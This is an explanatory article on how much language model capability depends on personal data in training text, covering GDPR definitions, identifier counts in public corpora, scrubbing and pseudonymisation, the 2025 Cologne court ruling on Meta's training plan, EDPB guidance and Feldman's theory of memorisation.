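# How much language model capability depends on personal data

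## What counts as personal data in training text, and what it means to depend on it

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of existing writing, much of it by or about identifiable people, including news reports, court judgments, forum threads, family blogs and staff pages with phone numbers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 2018, covers the use of that text. Developers who use such text usually have to show that no less intrusive method would serve their purpose as well, and many argue that none would. Whether they are right depends largely on how much worse a model gets when its developer removes or disguises the personal data, which researchers can partly measure.

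### How a model learns, and what it can then do

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct next tokens slightly more likely. The procedure does not distinguish a rule of grammar from somebody's address, since both help with prediction. Much of the text comes from the web. The September 2026 release from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, contains 2.17 billion pages.

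Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as model conversations or one hospital's notes, to fit the model to a purpose. King and Saade (2026) point out in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, that models are more likely to memorise data they are trained on late in the process. This makes private records riskier to use in fine-tuning than in earlier training.

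"Capability" covers several abilities, and personal data probably matters much more to some than to others. One is general command of language and reasoning, such as writing a clear paragraph, following an instruction or drawing a conclusion from premises. Another is using a supplied document, as when a user pastes in a contract and asks who owes what to whom. A third is closed-book recall, which means answering factual questions from what the model learned in training, without a document. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) gives the example that a model could not place the Eiffel Tower in Paris without some memorisation.

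A model cannot state a politician's date of birth from memory unless the date, or something that implies it, was in the training text. It is much less obvious that a model needs real people's birthdays to learn what a birthday is. Recalling facts and learning general concepts are not entirely separate, though. Nolte and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a model must memorise some of its training data to generalise at all.

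### Why personal data is wider than names and numbers

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a living human being rather than a company. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the term "potentially encompasses all kinds of information, not only objective but also subjective" (quoted by Nolte and colleagues). A pupil's online complaint about a named teacher is therefore the teacher's personal data, whether or not the complaint is fair.

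Information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an independent body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR across the EU, explains both parts of this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for consultation in July. According to the draft, information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The person is identifiable if somebody could tell them apart from others, and so treat them differently, by means reasonably likely to be used, which can include information that only a third party holds.

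Data can be personal without including a name. Nolte and colleagues mention browsing histories, which can identify an individual when combined with IP addresses or when someone examines the pattern of sites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a companion draft, include the case of a developer who collects up to twenty years of social media and forum pages that contain no direct identifiers. The Board still treats the people behind those pages as having data protection rights.

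Two further features of the definition make it harder to claim that a corpus is free of personal data. First, whether a text is personal data can depend on who has it. If a hospital sends an independent institute patient records that the institute cannot trace to anyone, the same records may be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. Second, the GDPR still covers personal information after it has been published. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's privacy law, by contrast, exempts much of what people have themselves made public.

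The European definition looks fairly stable for now. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep it in their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

An identifier is much narrower than personal data. It is a piece of text that points directly to one person, such as a name, an email address or an ID number. Software that cleans training text looks for identifiers because it can find them. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes one of the more ambitious of these tools, which sorts what it finds into 29 types across 35 languages. It also has two optional labels for phrases that refer to a person or an organisation without naming them, such as "the defendant's sister". But the tool still marks only phrases and leaves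 the surrounding story unchanged, and that story often reveals who somebody is.

### Five kinds of personal data

Experiments almost always remove or disguise only some of the personal data in training text. A model could learn very different things from different kinds of personal data, so it is useful to distinguish five kinds.

- Contact and ID details: email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, bank and passport numbers. Most of them follow a fixed format, so simple pattern-matching finds many of them.
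- Names of private people and facts about them: a shopkeeper's illness, a divorce, the defendant in a minor case.
- Facts about public figures, such as politicians, athletes and actors. These are personal data too, but users have ordinary reasons to ask a chatbot about them.
- Text written by identifiable people. A blog post about soup is personal data if a reader can tell who wrote it, even though it gives away little besides its author's views on soup.
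- User records and chat logs: patient notes, support tickets, conversations with chatbots. Developers get these from customers or partners and not from the open web. King and Saade report that six major US developers all use customers' chats for further training by default, and that at least two big chatbots offer no way to opt out.

Real text mixes these categories. For example, a nurse's forum post that criticises a health minister, mentions the nurse's own back injury and ends with an email address contains four of the five.

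Personal data is hard to remove from text written by identifiable people. A developer can delete a phone number and keep the paragraph around it. But if the paragraph itself is personal data because its author is identifiable, the developer can remove that data completely only by deleting the paragraph or cutting every link to its author. Some of those links may be in the writing itself. King and Saade warn that models may be able to infer a person's real identity from pseudonymous posts.

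### How much of it there is

There are decent counts for contact details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens drawn from web pages, research papers, patents, subtitles and legal text. They wrote search patterns for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers, with rules to exclude lookalikes such as part numbers and book numbers. They ran these patterns and an older set of detectors over the whole corpus, checked 1,750 of the hits by hand, and multiplied the raw totals by the share of checked hits that were real.

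| Type | Raw hits in the Pile | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Phone numbers without country code | 1.3 million | 0.28 million |

The correction matters most for phone numbers, where only about a fifth of the hits remain after it. Subramani and colleagues checked for false positives but not for misses, so the estimates exclude identifiers that the patterns didn't match. The estimates also exclude phone numbers from outside the US and Canada by design.

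The corrected figures add up to roughly 17.3 million items, or one for every 22,000 tokens. Even if each item took up ten tokens, they would make up less than 0.05% of the corpus. So if removing contact details makes a model less capable, the reduced amount of text can hardly be the reason.

Names are far more common and much harder to count. Hong and colleagues audited a random thousandth of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal information, flagged names in 1.3 million of the sample's 12.8 million captions, addresses in 370,000 and email addresses in 16,000. On inspection, the team found that many of the flags were wrong, so one caption in ten is only a rough estimate for names.

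They also searched for about 48,000 well-known people and found them in some 113,000 samples, with Donald Trump appearing far more often than anyone else. The other flagged names include private people, but also brands, cartoon characters and the dead. They manually confirmed 142 samples that linked a full name to a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Several came from news stories in which the person had agreed to an interview, but presumably not to other uses of their information. The team estimates that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés.

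These are image captions, which are shorter than ordinary prose and may well be denser in names. The underlying crawls date from 2014 to 2022, and the Pile is from 2020. No comparable audit exists for the corpora behind today's strongest models because, as King and Saade note, developers are reluctant to disclose their sources. Neither audit tried to count text by identifiable authors, which could easily be the largest kind of personal data. Companies keep chat logs private, so outsiders cannot count the personal data in them.

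### One passage in four versions

An invented example makes the usual treatments easier to compare. Dorota Finch, her brother and the town of Harnby do not exist.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | Dorota Finch lost her sense of smell in March, so her brother Alan now checks the dough at her bakery in Harnby. To join Dorota's rye course, write to dorota@finchbread.example or ring 01632 960147. |
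| Scrubbed | Dorota Finch lost her sense of smell in March, so her brother Alan now checks the dough at her bakery in Harnby. To join Dorota's rye course, write to EMAIL or ring PHONE. |
| Pseudonymised | PER1 lost her sense of smell in March, so her brother PER2 now checks the dough at her bakery in LOC1. To join PER1's rye course, write to EMAIL1 or ring PHONE1. |
| Synthetic | A baker who can no longer smell may need a colleague to judge when the dough is ready. Small bakeries that teach classes often take bookings by email or phone. |

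The raw version can teach a model some ordinary English, a little practical knowledge (bakers judge dough partly by smell) and something about keeping track of people, since the course is Dorota's and not Alan's. It can also teach the model to tell a stranger about Dorota's health or recite the phone number. Models do pick up such details. Subramani and colleagues took 483 identifiers that they had confirmed by hand in the Pile and gave Pythia-6.9b, an open model trained on that corpus, up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so a baker whose notice appeared once is at less risk than one whose page a hundred other sites copied.

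Scrubbing means automatically finding identifiers and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. The table shows a light scrub, similar to the one used for *The German Commons* (2025), an open corpus of 154 billion tokens. That scrub replaced email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card and bank account numbers and web links with generic strings, so that sentences stayed whole. A model trained on the scrubbed passage loses the phone number and the email address and practically nothing else. Dorota's illness still appears next to her name. A harsher scrub could replace every name with the label PERSON, but then the passage would mention a PERSON who has lost her sense of smell, a PERSON who checks the dough and a PERSON who runs a rye course, and readers could no longer tell whose course it is.

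Pseudonymisation avoids that by using consistent stand-ins. The labels in the table follow the scheme in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), where each placeholder gives the type of thing replaced and a number that stays the same throughout a document. A model could still learn from this version who needs help with the dough and whose course it is, but not that the person is Dorota Finch. Because most factual statements depend on a name, pseudonymisation reduces closed-book recall. If the software replaces place names too, recall suffers for the Eiffel Tower as much as for the baker. Realistic invented names would read more naturally than labels, but they would create small false statements about anyone who has those names.

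The pseudonymised passage may still be personal data. Nolte and colleagues stress that data legally remains personal data if somebody can trace it back to a person by using additional information. A regular customer would probably recognise a baker with a brother, a rye course and no sense of smell.

The synthetic version removes Dorota and keeps the general lesson. It may fail to teach the odd particulars of real lives or the way small businesses actually write, though these losses are harder to identify. A less thorough rewrite that kept the brother, the rye and the month of March would still point to Dorota, so synthetic text is not necessarily anonymous. It is also usually generated by a model that learned from real text.

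### Why a fair measure needs matched runs

The presence of personal data in a corpus is weak evidence that a model needs it. A capability depends on personal data to the extent that it gets worse when the data is removed and everything else stays the same. This capability loss can be large for one task and zero for another. Deleting data about public figures will, almost by definition, lower a model's score on a quiz about living politicians, but it may not affect the model's score on an arithmetic test.

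Keeping everything else the same is the difficult part. If a developer removes every forum page and the new model is worse at casual conversation, the cause might be the missing personal data, the smaller amount of text, or the loss of other forum content, such as plumbing advice. The remedy is to use matched runs, which are two or more training runs that differ only in how they treat the data in question. In this case the developer would top up the reduced corpus to its old length, and might add a third run that drops the same amount of text at random. Repeating runs also helps, because two runs on identical data differ slightly by chance. To test a protection that is part of the training procedure, such as adding noise to each update, the developer keeps the text fixed and changes the procedure. Comparing two companies' finished products shows almost nothing, since they differ in size,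 data, budget and much else.

Even a matched comparison measures only the effect of the treatment that was actually applied. In an example Hong and colleagues describe, the curators of CommonPool trained image models with people's faces blurred and with faces left visible, and got similar benchmark scores. But Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces across the collection, so the comparison was between training on all of the faces and training on some of them. The similar scores therefore don't show that these models can do without faces, because the missed faces push the measured drop in performance towards zero. The same concern applies to any name-removal software that misses names.

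### The legal test

As Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the GDPR presumes that handling personal data is illegal unless there is a sound basis for it. Consent is rarely practical for scraped text, because the developer has no contact with the people in it, so private developers mostly rely on the ground of "legitimate interest". The EDPB sets three conditions for this, all of which must hold. First, the developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative; building a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it serves that interest and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Third, the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. Any loss of capability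 from leaving out personal data is most directly relevant to the necessity condition, because judging whether the alternative is equally effective requires comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it.

The member states' October 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus would write this ground into the GDPR explicitly for developing and operating AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position before February 2027.

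## The argument that models need personal data

In May 2025 Meta had to convince a German court that it could not train its language models as well without what Europeans post on Facebook and Instagram. It had announced its plan to train on these posts in June 2024. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a German law scholar's critical account of the case, quotes Meta as saying at the time that the training would make its AI "work better for" Europeans by using data that "reflect their cultures, languages and history". Meta postponed the plan after regulators raised concerns, added a right to object and some treatment of identifiers, and set a new starting date of 27 May 2025. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

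### What developers argue

Part of the argument is that a general assistant needs an enormous amount of text. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, acknowledges this. heise online's *Cologne ruling*, a German news report, quotes its reference to "huge amounts of text, images, videos and other data". Scale alone doesn't show that any of the text has to be about people, but in practice developers can't find that much text without people in it. According to the Cologne court's press release, quoted in Loschelder's *Darf Meta personenbezogene Daten für ihr KI-Training verwenden?* (2025), the court agreed that training undoubtedly needs large amounts of data and that nobody can reliably anonymise all of it.

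The European definition of personal data is so broad that this argument is hard to dismiss. A developer who wanted a corpus with no personal data would have to discard much of what people write to one another. But the model would then perform worse mainly because it had less text. The law may treat personal data as necessary when nobody can separate it from useful text, but that doesn't mean the model learns anything from the personal data itself.

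Meta made a more specific claim about local language and culture. It told the court that it needed users' posts to adapt its planned conversational assistant, which would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft texts, to regional customs. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), a supportive commentary by a law firm, reports that the court considered broad, representative datasets from the EU essential for culturally and linguistically relevant AI. Posts might help because newspapers and statutes, though they contain plenty of German, are a poor guide to how neighbours in Cologne joke with each other about carnival. It is unclear how much the posts add to the other German text a developer could use, such as *The German Commons*.

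Developers can also argue that users ask assistants about people, such as which minister resigned or who coaches the national team. Recalling such facts without looking them up is the clearest case in which the personal content itself matters. This argument is much stronger for public figures than for private individuals, since few users have any reason to ask a chatbot about a stranger's back injury.

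### What the Cologne court accepted

The court dismissed the application on 23 May 2025. It agreed with the association that Meta bore the burden of proving necessity. But in injunction proceedings a party only has to make its case credible, which in German law means showing that it is somewhat more likely true than not.

The consumer association had proposed milder alternatives, in which Meta would train on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on "flywheel" data, meaning users' conversations with Meta's own AI. It also argued that Meta had to show that it needed every data point. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court accepted Meta's answer that anonymised data or flywheel data alone would lead to an "inferior product". Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reports that Meta credibly showed it had examined synthetic data and found it less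 suitable.

The judges also rejected web scraping as an alternative. They reasoned that it would intrude further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not cover the scraped pages, and that it would not supply the regional data Meta wanted. They added that if legitimate interest can justify AI training in principle, courts must not attach conditions that no developer could meet.

The court had no doubt that Meta depended on large amounts of data. It was less certain that Meta needed these particular posts to adapt its AI to regions, but considered this at least more likely than not. At the hearing, the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, who supervises Meta locally, also accepted in principle that the data was necessary. He doubted this only for especially intrusive details, such as number plates and credit card numbers.

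The court accepted this claim for data that Meta had already partly cleaned. Taylor Wessing writes that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, while heise online reports that identifiers, including full names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, national ID numbers, bank accounts and number plates, entered the dataset only in unstructured, "tokenized" form. Both agree that Meta took steps to de-identify the data, so it is hard to read the ruling as a finding that models need people's phone numbers. The successful claim was about text and pictures by and of real people. Faces stayed visible in the photos, and neither side disputed that the cleaned data were still personal data.

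The evidence was thin. Pesch reports that the court relied on statements by a Meta product director. The judgment calls them affirmations in lieu of an oath, which are formal statements that are a crime to make falsely under German law. Two people at the hearing, one from the plaintiff's side and one independent observer, told Pesch that the statements were informal. Pesch doesn't suggest that they were untrue, but argues that the judges should have asked for more support. None of these accounts mentions a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the posts. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knows whether social media posts will substantially improve its Llama models.

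Two details in Pesch's account suggest that Meta's need for personal data was less uniform than the ruling implies. At the hearing, the judges reportedly proposed that Meta wait two or three months or begin with data from only one platform. Meta refused and called the single-platform option impossible. Later in 2025, a Dutch foundation tried to stop the training in another German court, which dismissed the application for lack of urgency. In that case, Meta stated that it would not train Llama on technical logs or data from its partners because they were useless for training. If Meta can judge that some of its personal data has no training value, it could presumably also rank posts, comments and photos by how much each contributes.

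The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how models learn. It shows what a developer could persuade a court to accept in the eleven days between the application on 12 May and the decision.

### Whether the rules ask for the impossible

Freshfields concludes more broadly from the case that a blanket ban on personal data in training would make AI training in Europe "virtually impossible". That is plausible, given how much text the definition of personal data covers. But the consumer association made a narrower request, that Meta stop using Facebook and Instagram posts without consent. Even if a developer cannot avoid all personal data, it may not need a particular collection.

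The complaint came up again in July 2026, when the EDPB published its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidelines ask developers, among other things, to set precise criteria before collection, exclude sensitive types of website and filter for ID numbers afterwards. Privacy World, a blog linked to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the draft is inconsistent because the Board concedes that a developer who crawls the web without a fixed target may not know what personal data it holds, but imposes duties that only a developer with this knowledge could properly carry out. The developer has to prepare filters for categories of data before collection starts, but finds out only later what the collection contains.

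The blog makes a similar criticism of the Board's position on deletion. The Board accepts that developers cannot currently delete personal data from a trained model, yet it lets them improve their legal position with output filters, which stop a model from displaying the data but leave it in the parameters. This criticism shows that a duty to delete may be unworkable, but also that the risk to people is harder to undo than the draft allows, which is a reason for more care before training.

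The evidence for the objection does not support the word "impossible". Privacy World itself concludes that a developer can still define criteria, exclude sources, apply filters and record these steps. It wants the Board to admit that it is really setting a standard of diligence. The argument about unknown contents also does not help Meta much in the Cologne case, because Meta was collecting posts from accounts on its own platforms. The guidelines may still change, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of 2026.

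### Why cases seen only once can matter

None of these legal arguments explains why a model would learn anything valuable from one obscure person's post, but a theory in Feldman (2019), *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, might. Feldman wanted to explain why classifiers, which are programs that learn to label examples, typically reproduce 95% to 100% of their training labels, even wrong ones, while often labelling only 50% to 80% of new examples correctly. He proved that on some data a learner that ignores oddities does worse, contrary to the standard view that a good learner should ignore them and find the general pattern.

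The data are long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. For pictures of birds, a kind might be one species photographed from one angle. The learner has no advance information about how common each kind is, and it may be unable to label a kind correctly until it has seen an example. In a training set of n examples, some kinds will turn up exactly once. A few of these each make up about 1/n of all cases, so they will probably appear again. Others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. One example isn't enough to tell the two apart, so a learner that forgets one-off examples loses the useful ones too.

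Feldman's main result puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of one-off training examples that the trained model gets wrong

The price per example, τ₁, depends on n and on how common the different kinds are:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the frequencies that kinds can have. The formula gives the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If such kinds are fairly common on average, forgetting them substantially increases the model's error.

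In an invented example, a program learns from 100 letters which department of a company should answer each one. Half of all letters belong to 50 uncommon kinds and the other half to 5,000 extremely rare kinds. The program sends every letter of a kind it has not learned to the wrong department.

| | Uncommon kinds | Freak kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of all letters, per kind | 1% | 0.01% |
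| Kinds expected exactly once in 100 letters | 18.5 | 49.5 |
| Accuracy lost by forgetting them | 18.5 points | 0.5 points |

About 68 of the 100 training letters are one-offs. The average frequency of their kinds, τ₁, is (18.5 × 1% + 49.5 × 0.01%) ÷ 68, or about 0.28%. A program that gets all 68 wrong loses 68 × 0.28%, or about 19 percentage points. Nearly all of this loss comes from the 18 or so uncommon kinds, but since the program cannot distinguish them from the freaks, it has to learn all 68 letters to be sure of learning the uncommon ones.

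Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to learn lowers its accuracy by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, a model that learned none of these one-off examples would be about 7 points less accurate than the best possible model, which would itself be wrong about 15% of the time. If the number of kinds stays fixed, the gap shrinks as the data grow, to a little over 3 points with 500,000 examples. How far the argument applies to very large training sets therefore depends on whether more text keeps bringing new kinds of case, as human writing probably does.

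Learning a one-off example means memorising it if nothing else in the data would have led the model to the right answer. Feldman measures this by comparing the model's chance of labelling an example correctly after training with and without that example. If the chance is 95% with it and 15% without it, the score is 0.8, and Feldman suggests counting examples that score above a threshold such as 0.5 as memorised. This is related to the privacy concern but not identical to it, because a model can memorise a label in this sense without being able to recite the example.

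Any method that prevents memorisation therefore reduces accuracy on long-tailed data. Feldman cites image classifiers trained with differential privacy, a technique that strictly limits how much any single example can affect the result. They scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without it. The theory also implies that accuracy falls more for less frequent groups, where a model has little else to learn from. This is probably the best theoretical support for Meta's point about regions, because small languages and local customs are in the tail.

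Later work has extended and qualified the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare things it has memorised, which makes them useful beyond the cases they came from. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that some rare examples a model memorises have no significant effect on any test case, and that useful rare examples look the same in training as mislabelled or low-quality ones. Most of the early evidence came from images, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites a further proof that learners must memorise one-off cases, but considers it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

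### From rare examples to identifiable people

Feldman's proof is about rare examples, whether or not they concern people. An error message from an obsolete printer is rare but contains no personal data. Much personal data is common. Politicians' names appear constantly, and a blog post about soup resembles thousands of others even if its author is easy to identify. To conclude from the proof that models need personal data, one has to show that the rare examples a model benefits from are also the ones about people, and that they stop being useful once those people are no longer identifiable.

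The argument fails fairly clearly for contact details. The proof assumes that the learner knows nothing beforehand about which kinds of case will come up again, but developers know that email addresses have a recognisable format and that a private person's address almost never helps to answer anyone else's question. Dorota Finch's phone number, from the invented bakery notice, is like the freak letters in the table, except that the developer can spot it in advance and delete it with very little loss.

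Names are harder, because nobody can tell which obscure councillor will be a minister in five years. A list of well-known people preserves only the facts about those who are already famous. If the name is the answer, as in a question about who holds an office, removing it removes what the model had to learn, and Feldman's reasoning applies quite directly. The model will probably get wrong any such fact that appeared once and that users later ask about. The experiments on replacing every name before training measure the size of this loss.

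But much of what is rare in a personal story remains when the name is removed. The pseudonymised bakery notice still contains the unusual and possibly useful fact that a baker who has lost her sense of smell may need somebody else to check the dough. A model can memorise that fact equally well whether the text has PER1 or Dorota Finch, though the other details may still identify her.

The theorem is also about accuracy on new examples from the same mixture as the training data. For a language model, that would mean predicting more web text, including the phone numbers. Users ask for other things, such as a summary or working code, so they might not mind if a model got noticeably worse at predicting web pages. Feldman's result for more realistic data also requires that getting one example of a kind right makes the learner more likely to get others of that kind right. Feldman shows that this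 holds for some simpler methods and argues that it probably holds for neural networks too. But a fact about a private person often has no others of its kind. For example, learning one shopkeeper's diagnosis doesn't help a model predict another's.

The inference that rare data is personal is most convincing for text written by identifiable people. Suppose that a dialect has few written sources, and that some of the best are posts by a handful of speakers whom anyone in the area would recognise from their turns of phrase. A model may have to learn from those posts to handle the dialect well, but the phrasing that makes them useful also reveals who wrote them. Software that deletes names would leave the posts both useful and identifiable.

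## The arguments that models can do without personal data, or that it depends on the purpose

Many critics of the developers' position start with how text gets into a corpus. A crawler, the program that collects web pages, follows the links it finds, so a few starting pages can lead it to a large part of the internet. Nobody picks out Dorota Finch's bakery notice because a model would benefit from it. These critics conclude that most personal data in training text is a by-product of bulk collection, and that developers could leave out much of it with little harm to their models.

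Other critics, many of them computer scientists, think the question cannot be answered until somebody decides what the model is for, how to measure its quality and how large a drop in quality is acceptable. Their objection applies equally to developers who call personal data indispensable and campaigners who call it unnecessary.

### Personal data as a by-product

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025) that developers have scraped almost all publicly accessible data on the internet to train the general models behind generative AI applications. It says especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, makes up only a small part of the total, though it considers that part unlawfully obtained. The small share suggests that a developer could remove this data without noticeably shrinking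 the corpus. Ordinary personal data presumably makes up far more of the text, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

noyb, an Austrian advocacy group led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, made a similar case against Meta. Reuters' *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reports that the group sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025, less than two weeks before Meta planned to start training on Europeans' posts. In its own statement, noyb called it absurd that Meta should need the data of everyone who had used Facebook or Instagram in the past twenty years. It wanted Meta to ask for consent, and argued that if 10% of users agreed, their posts would be enough for a model to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no access to social media data and still outcompete Meta.

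The 10% figure looks like a judgement rather than a measurement. People who consent may also differ from people who don't. If the remaining speakers of a dialect are mostly older users who ignore the consent request, a tenth of all users could include almost none of them. The comparison with OpenAI and Mistral has the usual weakness of comparing finished products, but still makes it hard to believe that a strong general assistant needs Facebook posts. The comparison is less relevant to Meta's narrower claim about regional customs, which the Cologne court accepted nine days later.

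Like the consumer association in Cologne, noyb was asking Meta to use less personal data, and only from people who had agreed, rather than to stop using it altogether.

In *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, Korff (2024), an emeritus professor of international law, objects to the collection itself. Korff argues that a scraper can hardly avoid collecting sensitive data, such as somebody's illness or political opinions. If a developer collects it together with other data, EU case law treats the whole set as sensitive. Filtering out the sensitive data before training does not help, because collecting data already counts as processing it.

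In October 2024, in a case between Schrems and Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Korff thinks the same principle applies to scraping for commercial AI, and concludes that bulk scraping violates the GDPR unless the developer clearly limits it to relevant and necessary data and to a certain period.

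The step from advertising to AI training is probably the weakest part of this argument. An advertiser builds a profile of each user, whereas the developer of a language model usually has no interest in any particular person in the corpus. Korff's conclusion also doesn't depend on how good a model would be without the data, because unlawful collection would still be unlawful even if the model were much less capable without it. Korff has remained critical. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a Swedish law firm's summary of a 78-page paper by Korff, reports his view that exceptions in the AI Act weaken the rules on sensitive data where people need them most.

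### What the European Data Protection Board asks for

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) accepts that developers may need some personal data but expects them to justify the amount. It advises national regulators that using personal data is not necessary if a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. Otherwise, regulators should ask whether less intrusive alternatives could achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Technical safeguards can help a developer pass this test even if they don't make the data anonymous.

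The Opinion also contains the Board's checklist for developers who claim that their finished model is anonymous. It covers how the developer chose its sources, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if it rejected them, why. It also covers how the developer filtered out irrelevant personal data and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy.

According to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Board sets a high bar for necessity and may have left some of its advice ambiguous on purpose. One important ambiguity is whether a slightly worse model is an acceptable alternative. The Board's phrase "just as effectively" suggests that it is not. But in a footnote the Board quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, from a 2008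 case about a central German register of residents from other EU countries. Maduro wrote that an alternative need not be the most effective one and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Such opinions don't bind the Court.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 90% of test questions correctly after training on raw text and 88% after training on pseudonymised text, and that 85% would be good enough for its users. The raw text is necessary if the pseudonymised text has to be equally effective, but not if it only has to be adequate.

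The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, which were open for public comment until 30 October, turn this general advice into practical steps for scraping. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, list the data it intends to collect, and leave out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions and location data. It should also skip sites that mainly minors use and sites that block crawlers. During and after collection, it should filter out items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Where feasible, it should replace some or all real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest. The Board also mentions replacing names with placeholders and removing duplicates as ways to reduce the effect on the people concerned.

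In the draft, the Board writes that data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that developers may use only the personal data they need, does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. In one example, a developer of a text generator uses only freely accessible pages whose authors have clearly made the content public. The developer also respects copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. The Board thinks this developer would generally meet the third condition for legitimate interest, the balance against people's rights, although the example does not mention removing names.

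The Board is also more lenient than Korff about sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. It suggests, based on a ruling about search engines, that a developer may stay within the law if it tries to keep such data out, deletes what gets through and prevents the model from revealing it. Although both criticise bulk collection, Korff would forbid most untargeted scraping, and the Board would allow a good deal of it with safeguards.

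### Necessary for what purpose, and by what measure

CIPL (2025), a paper from a think tank's forum for the data protection officers who apply these rules, finds that the legal analysis differs substantially with the technology, the stage of development and the source of the data. Computer scientists have also had difficulty turning the legal principle into a calculation.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat minimisation as an optimisation problem. They start with a table that has one row per person and one column per type of information, and look for the smallest set of entries that meets a condition:

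error of the model trained on the remaining entries − error of the model trained on the full table ≤ α

Both errors are measured on the full table. The amount of necessary data depends on α, the loss of quality that somebody is willing to accept, and the GDPR doesn't specify α.

One of their tests used data on customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. A simple classifier lost only 2% in accuracy with 18.75% of the entries, and 5% with 6.25% of them. The team then ran the same search five times from different random starting points, removing three quarters of the entries each time. No two of the remaining sets overlapped by more than 25.51%. If overlap means the share of one set that also appears in the other, two random quarters of the table would overlap by about as much.

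This makes it hard to call any particular person's data necessary, because other people's data can take its place. The consumer association in Cologne had demanded that Meta show a need for every data point. If these results apply to language models, no developer could do that, though a developer may still need a certain quantity of data.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that a smaller dataset is not necessarily safer. They cut a set of handwritten digit images to about a fifth of its size, and an attacker could still match most of the reduced images to the originals. Removing the most distinctive details first more than halved this risk for the same loss of accuracy, so which data a developer removes can matter more than how much. The tests used small tables and simple models, so they are better evidence about the logic of the legal rule than about how much text a language model needs.

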